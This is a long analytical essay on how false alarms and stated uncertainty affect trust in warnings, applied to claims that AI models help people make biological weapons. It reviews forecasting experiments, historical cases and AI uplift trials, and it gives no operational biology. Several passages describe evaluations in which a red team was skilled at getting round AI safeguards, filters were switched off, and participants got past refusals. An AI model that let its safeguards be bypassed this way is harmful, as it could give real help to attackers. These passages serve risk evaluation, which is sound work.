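Waiting to issue a warning until the danger is more certain reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. The alternative is to warn just as often and say how likely the danger is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared the two approaches in a game about icy roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

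Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost 1,000 dollars, and failing to salt before a freeze cost 5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised them each night, recommending salt to some players once the chance of freezing reached 10 percent and to others only once it reached 20, 30 or 40 percent. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability. The roads froze on 18 of the nights, so the freezes that each version of the aid missed can be counted.

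| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Average trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Average trust, advice and probability (1 to 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Players tended to trust the aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, though their trust in every version stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The most reluctant version missed 11 of the 18 freezes, yet players trusted it more than the one that advised salt almost every night. However, they followed its advice less closely than that of the 20 and 30 percent versions. People who warn only when they are nearly certain may likewise miss most of the real dangers and still earn more trust than those who warn often.

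When the aid advised salt at a probability of 20 percent or more, the best threshold, players who were shown the probability made better decisions and were more likely to follow the advice. Their trust also seemed higher, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without showing the probability made no significant difference to decisions, compliance or trust. LeClerc concluded that the benefit of stating the probability was much larger than the harm from false alarms.

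The players were mostly teenagers who could win a few dollars, and they found out after every decision whether the road had frozen. The probabilities were also good because they were based on real forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 3 percent has no comparable record to calculate from, so giving a number might not earn them the same trust.

People often worry that admitting uncertainty makes a speaker look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

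On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence caused a statistically significant drop. It also slightly reduced trust in the report's writers, though not in the second experiment. The range left trust in the writers practically unchanged.

These experiments were about existing facts rather than predictions, and participants never learned whether a figure had been wrong. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) tested COVID-19 statistics during the pandemic, including projections, which are closer to warnings. Numerical ranges again had little effect, and people trusted the source as much as before. In its *Paper Summary*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the risks of AI, interpreted the earlier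 work to mean that expressing uncertainty in numbers is fine.

Warnings about AI and biology often use the kind of wording that damaged trust most in the experiments. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger admits uncertainty without indicating how much. The experiments suggest that a rough range would do less damage, provided the company has some basis for one.

### What a listener should conclude from a failed warning

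It can be reasonable to trust someone less after a false alarm, and how much less depends on what they claimed. Suppose a listener hears a warning from a stranger who is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful warner's predictions come true 60 percent of the time, and a careless one's 10 percent. Before seeing any results, the listener should give the warning a 35 percent chance of coming true, the average of the two.

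If careful warners are wrong 40 percent of the time and loose ones 90 percent, a warner who is equally likely to be either has a 35 percent chance of being right. After one failed warning, the chance that this warner is careful drops from 50 percent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. After a second, it drops to 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.9²), or about 16 percent. The chance that the next warning is right is then 0.16 × 60 percent plus 0.84 × 10 percent, or about 18 percent, which is roughly half the original 35 percent.

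Now suppose a warner says that each danger has a 5 percent chance of happening, and is either right each time or should have said 1 percent. The listener again starts out undecided between the two, and so gives the first warning a 3 percent chance of coming true. Either way the danger probably won't happen, so when it doesn't, the listener learns little about whether the warner overstated it.

| Non-events so far | Belief in the next warning, if warners are right 60% or 10% of the time | Belief in the next warning, if the true chance is 5% or 1% |
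| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 2.96% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 11% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% |

The possibility that overstated warnings weaken later ones is probably the best argument for stating a low probability when the warner believes it is low. Someone who says a pandemic is coming could lose a lot of credibility if the year passes without one, while someone who says there is a 5 percent chance would lose almost none. The drawback is that the more modest warning may get less television coverage.

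A correct warning can reverse the loss. If the warner in the first example issues a correct warning after two failures, belief in the next warning rises to about 37 percent, slightly higher than where it started. Tornado forecasters regularly get this chance to regain trust, which may help explain why people tolerate so many of their false alarms.

Losing belief in a warning also matters only if it changes what people do. In the road-salting game, a manager whose estimate fell from 35 to 18 percent should stop salting, because salting is worthwhile only above 20 percent. But if a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as the precaution, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent, and the same drop should make no difference. False alarms therefore do most damage to support for expensive safeguards. A legislator who has become sceptical of warnings about AI and biology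 still has good reason to support a cheap measure such as screening DNA orders.

All this assumes a listener who reasons well and remembers what the warner said. Lim and colleagues found that people had little idea how often their local warnings had been wrong, so real listeners may trust a warner with a poor record much more than they should. They may also trust a warner too little if one embarrassing failure is easier to remember than a dozen modest successes.

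### A commission, a bet and a vaccine

Warnings about biological catastrophe are much older than chatbots, and some gave dates that have now passed. In December 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, published *World at Risk*. The commission said that unless governments acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would "more likely than not" use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

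No terrorist attack of the kind the commission had in mind took place. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in August 2013, but the commission's forecast was about terrorists. A few Americans mailed letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to politicians that year. On a generous reading, those letters fit the forecast, but they killed nobody.

The commission could also point out that its forecast applied only if decisive action wasn't taken. But it would be awkward to argue that such action had prevented a biological attack, because in January 2010 the commission gave the American government an F for its ability to respond quickly to one.

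The failure should still count only moderately against the commission. If "more likely than not" meant 55 percent, its forecast left a 45 percent chance that nothing would happen. Someone who began equally confident in the commission and in a sceptic who put the risk at 5 percent should have ended 2013 about 32 percent confident in the commission, down from 50. Interest in the subject also continued in Washington. Another panel of prominent former officials began work on biodefence in 2014 and warned in 2015 that the country was badly prepared. This suggests that specialists can still be heard after a failed forecast, though it is weak evidence of what the public thought.

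Martin Rees, a British astronomer, made a clearer prediction in 2002, when he offered to bet that by 2020 bioterrorism or a biological accident, which he called "bioerror", would cause a million casualties in a single event. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that predictions of doom encourage fatalism, later took the other side. The bet was a good way to make a warning testable because it set a deadline and a minimum number of casualties.

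Then COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, and the bet became a dispute about where the virus came from. Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker won if it spread to people from an animal. Rees had specified nearly all the terms, but not how to establish the cause, and the evidence needed to settle it may no longer exist. An AI-assisted attack could leave the same problem, because investigators might find the culprit and still be unable to tell how much a chatbot had helped.

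The bet also shows the risk of calling a warning a false alarm too soon. In 2019 Rees looked almost certain to lose. Even if he did lose on the exact terms, anyone who had prepared for the accident he imagined would have been better prepared for the pandemic that followed.

The 1976 swine flu campaign is the most instructive of these cases because the government acted on the warning. In February, a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Scientists thought the strain was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. In December, the government suspended the campaign after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later research estimated the extra risk at about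 one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the official post-mortem, described how the uncertainty was lost before the warning reached the president. Experts privately disagreed about the chance of a pandemic, and some put it as low as 2 percent. Yet the health secretary told the budget office that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". If officials had described the chance as a few percent, the vaccine might still have been worth making, and nobody would have been embarrassed when no pandemic came that autumn. Some scientists suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have kept most of the protection without exposing millions to the side effects.

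The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job over the 1976 swine flu episode, and journalists still bring it up. Evidence that the episode made Americans ignore later warnings is harder to find. About 27 percent of Americans got the new vaccine during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, compared with roughly a fifth in 1976. This comparison can't rule out lasting damage, because the campaigns were 33 years apart and the later virus really was spreading, but it does make a complete loss of trust unlikely.

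People also resented the 1976 swine flu warning partly because of the vaccine's side effects, which included paralysis in some people. By contrast, people who shelter from a tornado that never comes lose half an hour in the basement and mostly feel relieved afterwards. If this difference holds generally, an exaggerated warning about AI will weaken later ones most when it leads to a burdensome rule, such as one that keeps virologists from doing their work for years.

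Three cases are too few to show how often old warnings were wrong. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, studied a larger set of alarms about technology, including nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He accepts that false alarms reduce regulators' credibility and make it harder to deal with the next risk. But he argues that some signs of a false alarm are visible from the start, including who raised it and what biases its main supporters had. Listeners who use such signs can assess each warning early instead of distrusting all warnings because one was wrong.

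### How warnings about AI differ

Few people who warn about AI and biology give a date, so listeners can't tell when a warning has failed, and the calculation above can't begin. Leaving out the date protects the warner from being proved wrong, but it also prevents them from building a good record. People may still lose patience after a few years without an attack, whether or not anyone predicted one.

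Anthropic said in 2023 that AI biosecurity risk could become real within two or three years. That period ended in 2026 without a known biological attack that depended on AI. But the warning was about what models would be able to do, and a model can be capable of helping an attacker even if no attacker uses it. Anthropic says it can no longer assure the public that its current models wouldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user. People could therefore disagree about whether the warning partly came true or was a false alarm, depending on whether they judge it by capabilities or by attacks.

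Tornado researchers have found the same confusion about what counts as a false alarm. According to Lim and colleagues, some people count any siren without a visible tornado as a false alarm, while others don't count a warning as false if the storm merely changed direction. Headlines make this confusion worse for AI warnings. In September 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had foiled a weapons plot, which the company never claimed. A reader who later heard that the experiments might be ordinary virology could reasonably feel misled, and Anthropic would lose credibility.

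A statement that a danger "cannot be ruled out" has a different weakness, which is that no event could contradict it. It is compatible even with a risk of one in a million. Companies have good reasons to talk this way when they take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. But a careful listener learns very little from such a statement, and a less careful one may mistake it for a prediction. If that happens, the company gets blamed for a false alarm, even though it never made a forecast that could have earned it credit.

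Warnings can also prevent what they predict. If people's responses to warnings avert half of the disasters that would otherwise happen, the careful warner from the earlier example will appear to be right only 30 percent of the time, and the loose one 5 percent. After two non-events, a listener who knows this should put the chance that the warner is careful at 35 percent rather than 16 percent. But anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. To be believed, they should be able to name the safeguard that people adopted because of the warning and explain how it would have stopped the disaster. Graham and Talent couldn't easily have done this for biology.

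The biggest difference may be that tornado warnings in the United States come from one agency, while the public hears about AI from companies, academics, campaigners and journalists, and may remember only that "experts" said something alarming. Suppose one careful warner and three loose ones speak equally often. A listener who can tell them apart should give the careful one's next warning a 60 percent chance of coming true, but a listener who hears them as a single voice should give it about 22 percent. The careful warner loses most of their credibility with the second listener without making a mistake, and can't recover it by being more careful. This gives people who take the risk seriously a strong reason to correct exaggerations by their own side, even when they agree with the conclusion.

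There is a little direct evidence about how people react to alarming claims about AI. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Headlines about the end of humanity made readers more worried about that, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't test the false-alarm effect, however, because participants didn't learn that any of the warnings had been wrong.

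The evidence on tornadoes is only a rough guide to how much overstated warnings about AI and biological weapons weaken later ones. People in the South hear many tornado warnings, some of which come true, and the safest response is usually easy and takes a few minutes. A legislator who hears about AI and biological weapons has never seen the event, may wait decades to learn whether the warning was right, and has to decide on rules that affect other people. False alarms could do more damage here than they do with tornadoes, because there are no accurate warnings to restore trust. On the other hand, a legislator has staff who can check what a warner actually claimed, which hardly anyone does during a tornado warning.

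The advice to state uncertainty in numbers probably carries over better, because it has worked for subjects as different as icy roads, tigers and COVID-19. Listeners can judge from even a rough figure whether a quiet year should surprise them. If experts had told Ford in 1976 that the chance of a pandemic was a few percent, he might still have ordered the vaccine, but he would have found it harder to explain why everyone needed it before a second outbreak.

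## How well the reassuring evidence has held up

Reassuring claims about AI and biology can be checked against the record, just as warnings can. People who downplay the risk usually cite a handful of experiments in which AI made no clear difference to how well people did. These are null results, meaning that the studies found no statistically significant difference, which does not prove that there is none. The early experiments have held up poorly. The largest experiment is more useful, but it supports a narrower claim than its headline figures suggest.

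### Two planning studies from 2024

In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study in which researchers played attackers. Twelve teams of about three people had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack for an invented group such as a doomsday cult. Eight teams had an AI model as well as the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts rated the plans written with AI about as feasible as the others, and none of the plans was viable.

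This study had a comparison group, unlike the MIT exercises of 2023, but only twelve teams took part. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to raise scores by nearly two standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect. That is about the gap between an average team and one that scores better than 97 percent of teams.

RAND itself thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to AI. Three extra teams, all with AI, are an example. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last. The other team, whose members were skilled at getting round AI safeguards, came first. RAND credited its success to diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. That team's plan had also skipped a scoring stage that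 lowered every other team's marks.

RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with. It said it hadn't measured how far beyond, and recommended monitoring newer models. The models it tested had their ordinary safeguards, and one often refused to answer, so the study provides little evidence about an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

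OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders marked their answers out of ten. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

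Whether the differences were statistically significant depended on the threshold. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A study that makes many comparisons is likely to find at least one such difference by luck, so OpenAI used a stricter threshold. With ten comparisons, for example, the usual correction lowers the threshold from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. OpenAI acknowledged in a note that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, argued that the correction had hidden a worrying result.

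The correction is standard practice, and OpenAI was open about its effect. But a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real effects, and a company looking for dangers has good reason to worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm. The threshold also doesn't change the estimate that biologists with GPT-4 scored nearly one point higher out of ten. With about 25 people each, the groups were too small to show whether the true difference was close to zero or twice as large.

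Both studies tested only planning, used models that are now several generations old, and had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect. They provided decent evidence against the more dramatic claims of 2023, but they provide almost none about the models of 2026.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The strongest reassuring result came from a randomised trial of practical laboratory work, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and they came in for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these participants, 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the best available models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched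 off.

The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

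Results for the separate tasks were a little more favourable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69 percent of the people with AI grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and that 18 percent produced the virus, compared with 12 percent. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, with 16 percent succeeding against 18. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also finished growing cells about six days sooner.

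One of these differences was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. In that group, 80 percent of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 63 percent of those without it. This trial also made many comparisons, so anyone who accepts OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons should discount this result too.

So few people finished the core tasks that the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks, including a warm-up and a measurement exercise, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62) and the chance of completing the whole core sequence by 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). Both ranges include no effect and a doubling. Choosing the analysis after seeing the data gave the researchers more freedom to find what they hoped for, but other versions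 of the model gave similar overall estimates.

The trial also tests reassuring estimates made by multiplying an attacker's chances of success at each step. Among the beginners without AI, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives about 1 percent, but nearly 7 percent completed all three, more than five times as many. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could start on the virus. The rest is probably because the same capable people tended to succeed at everything.

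### What a trial of this size can detect

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, the headline result would have been that AI users did better. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. For groups of 76 and a 6 percent success rate without AI, a standard calculation gives the following figures for power.

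| True success rate with AI | Chance that the trial finds a significant difference | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% (1.5 times) | 10% | 1,200 |
| 12% (2 times) | 25% | 350 |
| 18% (3 times) | 63% | 115 |
| 24% (4 times) | 88% | 60 |

If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four. Hong and colleagues used a more lenient test, which checks only whether AI helped, not whether it hindered. They calculated that even this test had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect that gap. The work was much harder for beginners than they had expected.

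So knowing only that the trial found no significant difference tells us little about whether AI doubled anyone's chances, but the actual counts tell us somewhat more. They are about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, even when each hypothesis is paired with the underlying rate that best fits the counts. They are about 18 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it quadrupled the rate. On these counts alone, a reader who began undecided between no effect and a doubling should now think a doubling 28 percent likely, and should more or less dismiss a quadrupling.

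Active Site reasonably claims "some confidence there was not a large effect". Given the trial and the results for individual steps, the best guess is that the chatbots helped modestly. The trial is strong evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't support the claim that chatbots are useless to beginners.

Some differences between the trial and a real attempt made success more likely, and others made it less likely. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for help online, and worked for an hourly wage and a bonus. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

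People with some training might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, while beginners often can't do either. If so, a model will probably help a struggling graduate student well before it helps a complete novice, and a government that waited for a positive result from a trial like this one would learn of the risk late.

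### Higher scores on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, seems to contradict the laboratory trial. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87) and did better on seven of eight sets of biology problems. Participants in both studies used much the same generation of models, so newer technology can't explain the difference.

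The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. That share rose from about 5 percent without AI to a little over 17 percent with it, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate but still wrong most of the time. The study also had fewer participants than the number of problems might suggest. Ten people without a science background did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, switching between working with and without AI, and 47 people with science and programming skills did the longer ones.

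One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the 322 troubleshooting questions behind Moulange's warning about tacit knowledge. In this study, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, which is more than the virologists' 22 percent. The test is unusually strict, so 22 percent is a better score for an expert than it looks. Each question has four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing on a question with five statements would be right about once in 32 tries.

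The comparison with experts is also not quite fair, because the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the paper describes the novices as having "ample time". But the rise from 5 to 28 percent among the novices is large, and the experts' time limit doesn't affect it.

AI models do much better on the test alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55 to 61 percent for the latest models, about the same as teams of top virologists. Novices with AI also often scored below the models alone across the eight sets of problems. They apparently rejected good advice or asked for it badly, which suggests that people could get considerably more from the same models as they learn to use them.

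The obvious objection to this study is that participants did no laboratory work. Scale AI, which ran it with SecureBio, accepts that any knowledge gained "would still need to be translated into real-world action". *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, makes the same objection and adds that most of the problems were too innocuous to trigger a safeguard. According to the paper's abstract, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting past safeguards, but according to the main text they only gave no indication of difficulty, so the figure would include people who never encountered a safeguard.

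AI failed to help novices on only one set, a long virology design problem on which they scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on, which left less for a chatbot to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence in either direction.

The paper concludes that AI may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", although it tested no practical skill and describes performance in the laboratory as an open question. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as does citing the Active Site trial to show that chatbots don't help. The computer study found a clear effect on an indirect measure, while the laboratory trial used a more direct measure but its result was unclear. The objection that the computer study took place on a screen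 also applies to the RAND and OpenAI studies, which tested only what people could write down.

### Bad advice as well as unpractised hands

Tacit knowledge seems the natural explanation for why the same models helped so much on a screen and so little in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to do something. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

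But the trial also contains evidence against this explanation. Growing cells was supposed to be the task that depended most on a trained eye and hand, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which is partly desk work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this for SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. To assemble the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and then a suitable method, and a chatbot ought to be able to help with both choices. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 chose the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if the other 44 had got the help they needed from the chatbot and then failed at the lab work.

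But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Of the 48 who requested materials but never finished, 31 were following a plan that was bound to fail.

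In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner has little chance of noticing this. The trial's null result therefore partly reflects the mistakes of particular models, and people who cite it as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public are blaming a lack of tacit knowledge for some failures that incorrect advice caused.

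This analysis has weaknesses too, though they don't change the count of people who used the wrong DNA. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench even with a sound plan, as Rodriguez and colleagues admit. The people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest, so 41 percent is probably too high for an ordinary beginner. The figure covers only the AI group, so we can't tell from it alone whether a search engine led people astray less often. SecureBio also has an interest in the answer because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test, whose value depends on whether good answers on a screen matter in a laboratory.

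Releasing a new model doesn't improve a beginner's manual skill, but the new model may well give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could show more uplift.

As a rough estimate from the trial's numbers, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA, or 32 percent instead of 16. But only 18 percent of the group produced the virus, a separate task for which the organisers supplied the DNA. Perfect advice about DNA assembly could therefore have raised the share who completed all three core tasks from 5 percent to at most 18 percent. That would be more than a threefold increase, but over four-fifths of these beginners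 would still have failed to finish. The limit would be higher if bad advice also held people back in producing the virus.

### What the experts expected

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of beginners would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

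| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is the trial's strongest reassuring evidence. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes in only about one in a million trials. Experts who had seen AI models beat virologists on written tests expected this performance to carry over to the laboratory, but in 2025 it mostly didn't.

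The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do with or without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started. They didn't expect AI to be especially powerful. Their two medians imply that it would multiply success by about 1.3, which happens to match the trial's later estimate for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists, their larger error could also be due to chance.

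Experts in an earlier survey by the same institute made a mistake in the opposite direction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts didn't expect this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that a model released in April 2025 had already done it.

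Experts had therefore expected AI to achieve high test scores later than it did, and had been too quick to expect that it would help beginners in a laboratory. Mentioning only one of these mistakes can make the experts look complacent or alarmist.

In the later survey, respondents estimated the risk for 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, even though AI had by then passed the mark that was expected to raise the risk fivefold. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results suggest that people don't always revise their estimates as much as they say they will.

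After respondents learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered the second time, 26 lowered their figure, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They were probably right to change their estimates only a little, because the trial tested just one of the things an attacker would need. By their own account, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

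### Waiting for a trial with newer models

No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still describing such trials as future work. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from written tests and from developers, who choose what to release. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic described a small trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI earned 64 percent of the marks and those with only the internet earned 37 percent, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

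That trial had a comparison group, and its participants were trained, unlike those in Active Site's trial. It was also a paper exercise, run by a company with commercial and safety reasons to care about the result. A sceptic can fairly treat it with the same caution that OpenAI's reassuring 2024 study deserved. But participants in the two studies were similar and faced similar questions, and the gain was clear in the newer study after being uncertain in the older one.

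Laboratory trials will always lag behind the models. Companies released four frontier models during the Active Site trial, according to one of the people who ran it, writing for METR, which tests AI systems. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year. The writer recommends running one about every six months, and says the main difficulty is finding people who can organise them. The delay is tolerable for a model that a company can still restrict if a trial shows that it is dangerous, but not for an open-weight release.

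The same writer also thinks trials may understate what AI can do outside them. Participants may need more time to learn how to use it, and 40 percent of the AI group never sent the chatbot a picture, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong. Programmers may also spend months after a model's release building tools that make it more useful.

A repeat of the same size could easily mislead people again. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7 percent of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks if someone reran the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. If they are right about 2030 and 6 percent succeed without AI, a trial with 76 people in each group would have only about a one in five chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 500 people in each group. Researchers could still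 learn a good deal from a smaller trial by measuring how far people get through each task, as this trial did, if they choose that as the main result before they start.

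## Whether downplaying has changed policy

If a downplaying argument changed a government's decision, it should have left some trace. Officials might cite it in the text of the decision, give it as their reason in public, or drop a safeguard soon after it appeared. Any of these can mislead, because officials cite studies to support what they had already decided, politicians give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and the timing of a dropped safeguard can be a coincidence. The search is also biased towards finding no influence, because an official who is reassured by an argument and never drafts a rule leaves no document.

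### The alarm of 2023 and an early reply

Warnings about AI and biology clearly influenced policy. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe how a news story in *Science* about the MIT classroom exercise prompted many reports, which helped bring the subject to senior policymakers' attention. Before the British AI safety summit of November 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons, and the summit's declaration included a similar warning. In the same week, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The first worrying capability in its definition of a powerful model was making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The order also required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power,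 and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

One practical result was a set of conditions on buying synthetic DNA with federal research money. In the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), officials explained that they were acting on the AI order and managing the risks of AI. Critics of downplaying would need similar evidence linking it to a policy decision. The MIT exercise was poor evidence, but it helped produce a safeguard that many sceptics like. That doesn't show that exaggeration was necessary, since the same officials also heard sounder warnings.

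The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that often argues against new technology rules, argued in April 2024 that early proposals to regulate AI because of biological threats would have stifled innovation without addressing the biosecurity concerns. In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, ITIF wrote that legislators had cited these threats when they called for a federal agency to oversee AI developers, and that some experts had wanted to ban open-source language models. It said that RAND, OpenAI and a congressional commission on biotechnology had then looked more closely and found little or no added risk.

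ITIF overstated what these studies showed. RAND's study had only twelve teams, and the gains in OpenAI's were uncertain rather than absent, yet ITIF presented the results as agreement among experts that chatbots don't significantly add to anyone's capabilities. ITIF also warned against premature regulation, but no government had adopted the proposals it was criticizing. The American government had instead ordered tests and DNA screening, and ITIF approved of stronger biosecurity rules as long as they were "technology neutral".

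Still, ITIF clearly used reassuring evidence from RAND's study to argue against rules. ITIF's influence is hard to trace, because any interested official could read the study directly.

### A reassuring sentence in an official report

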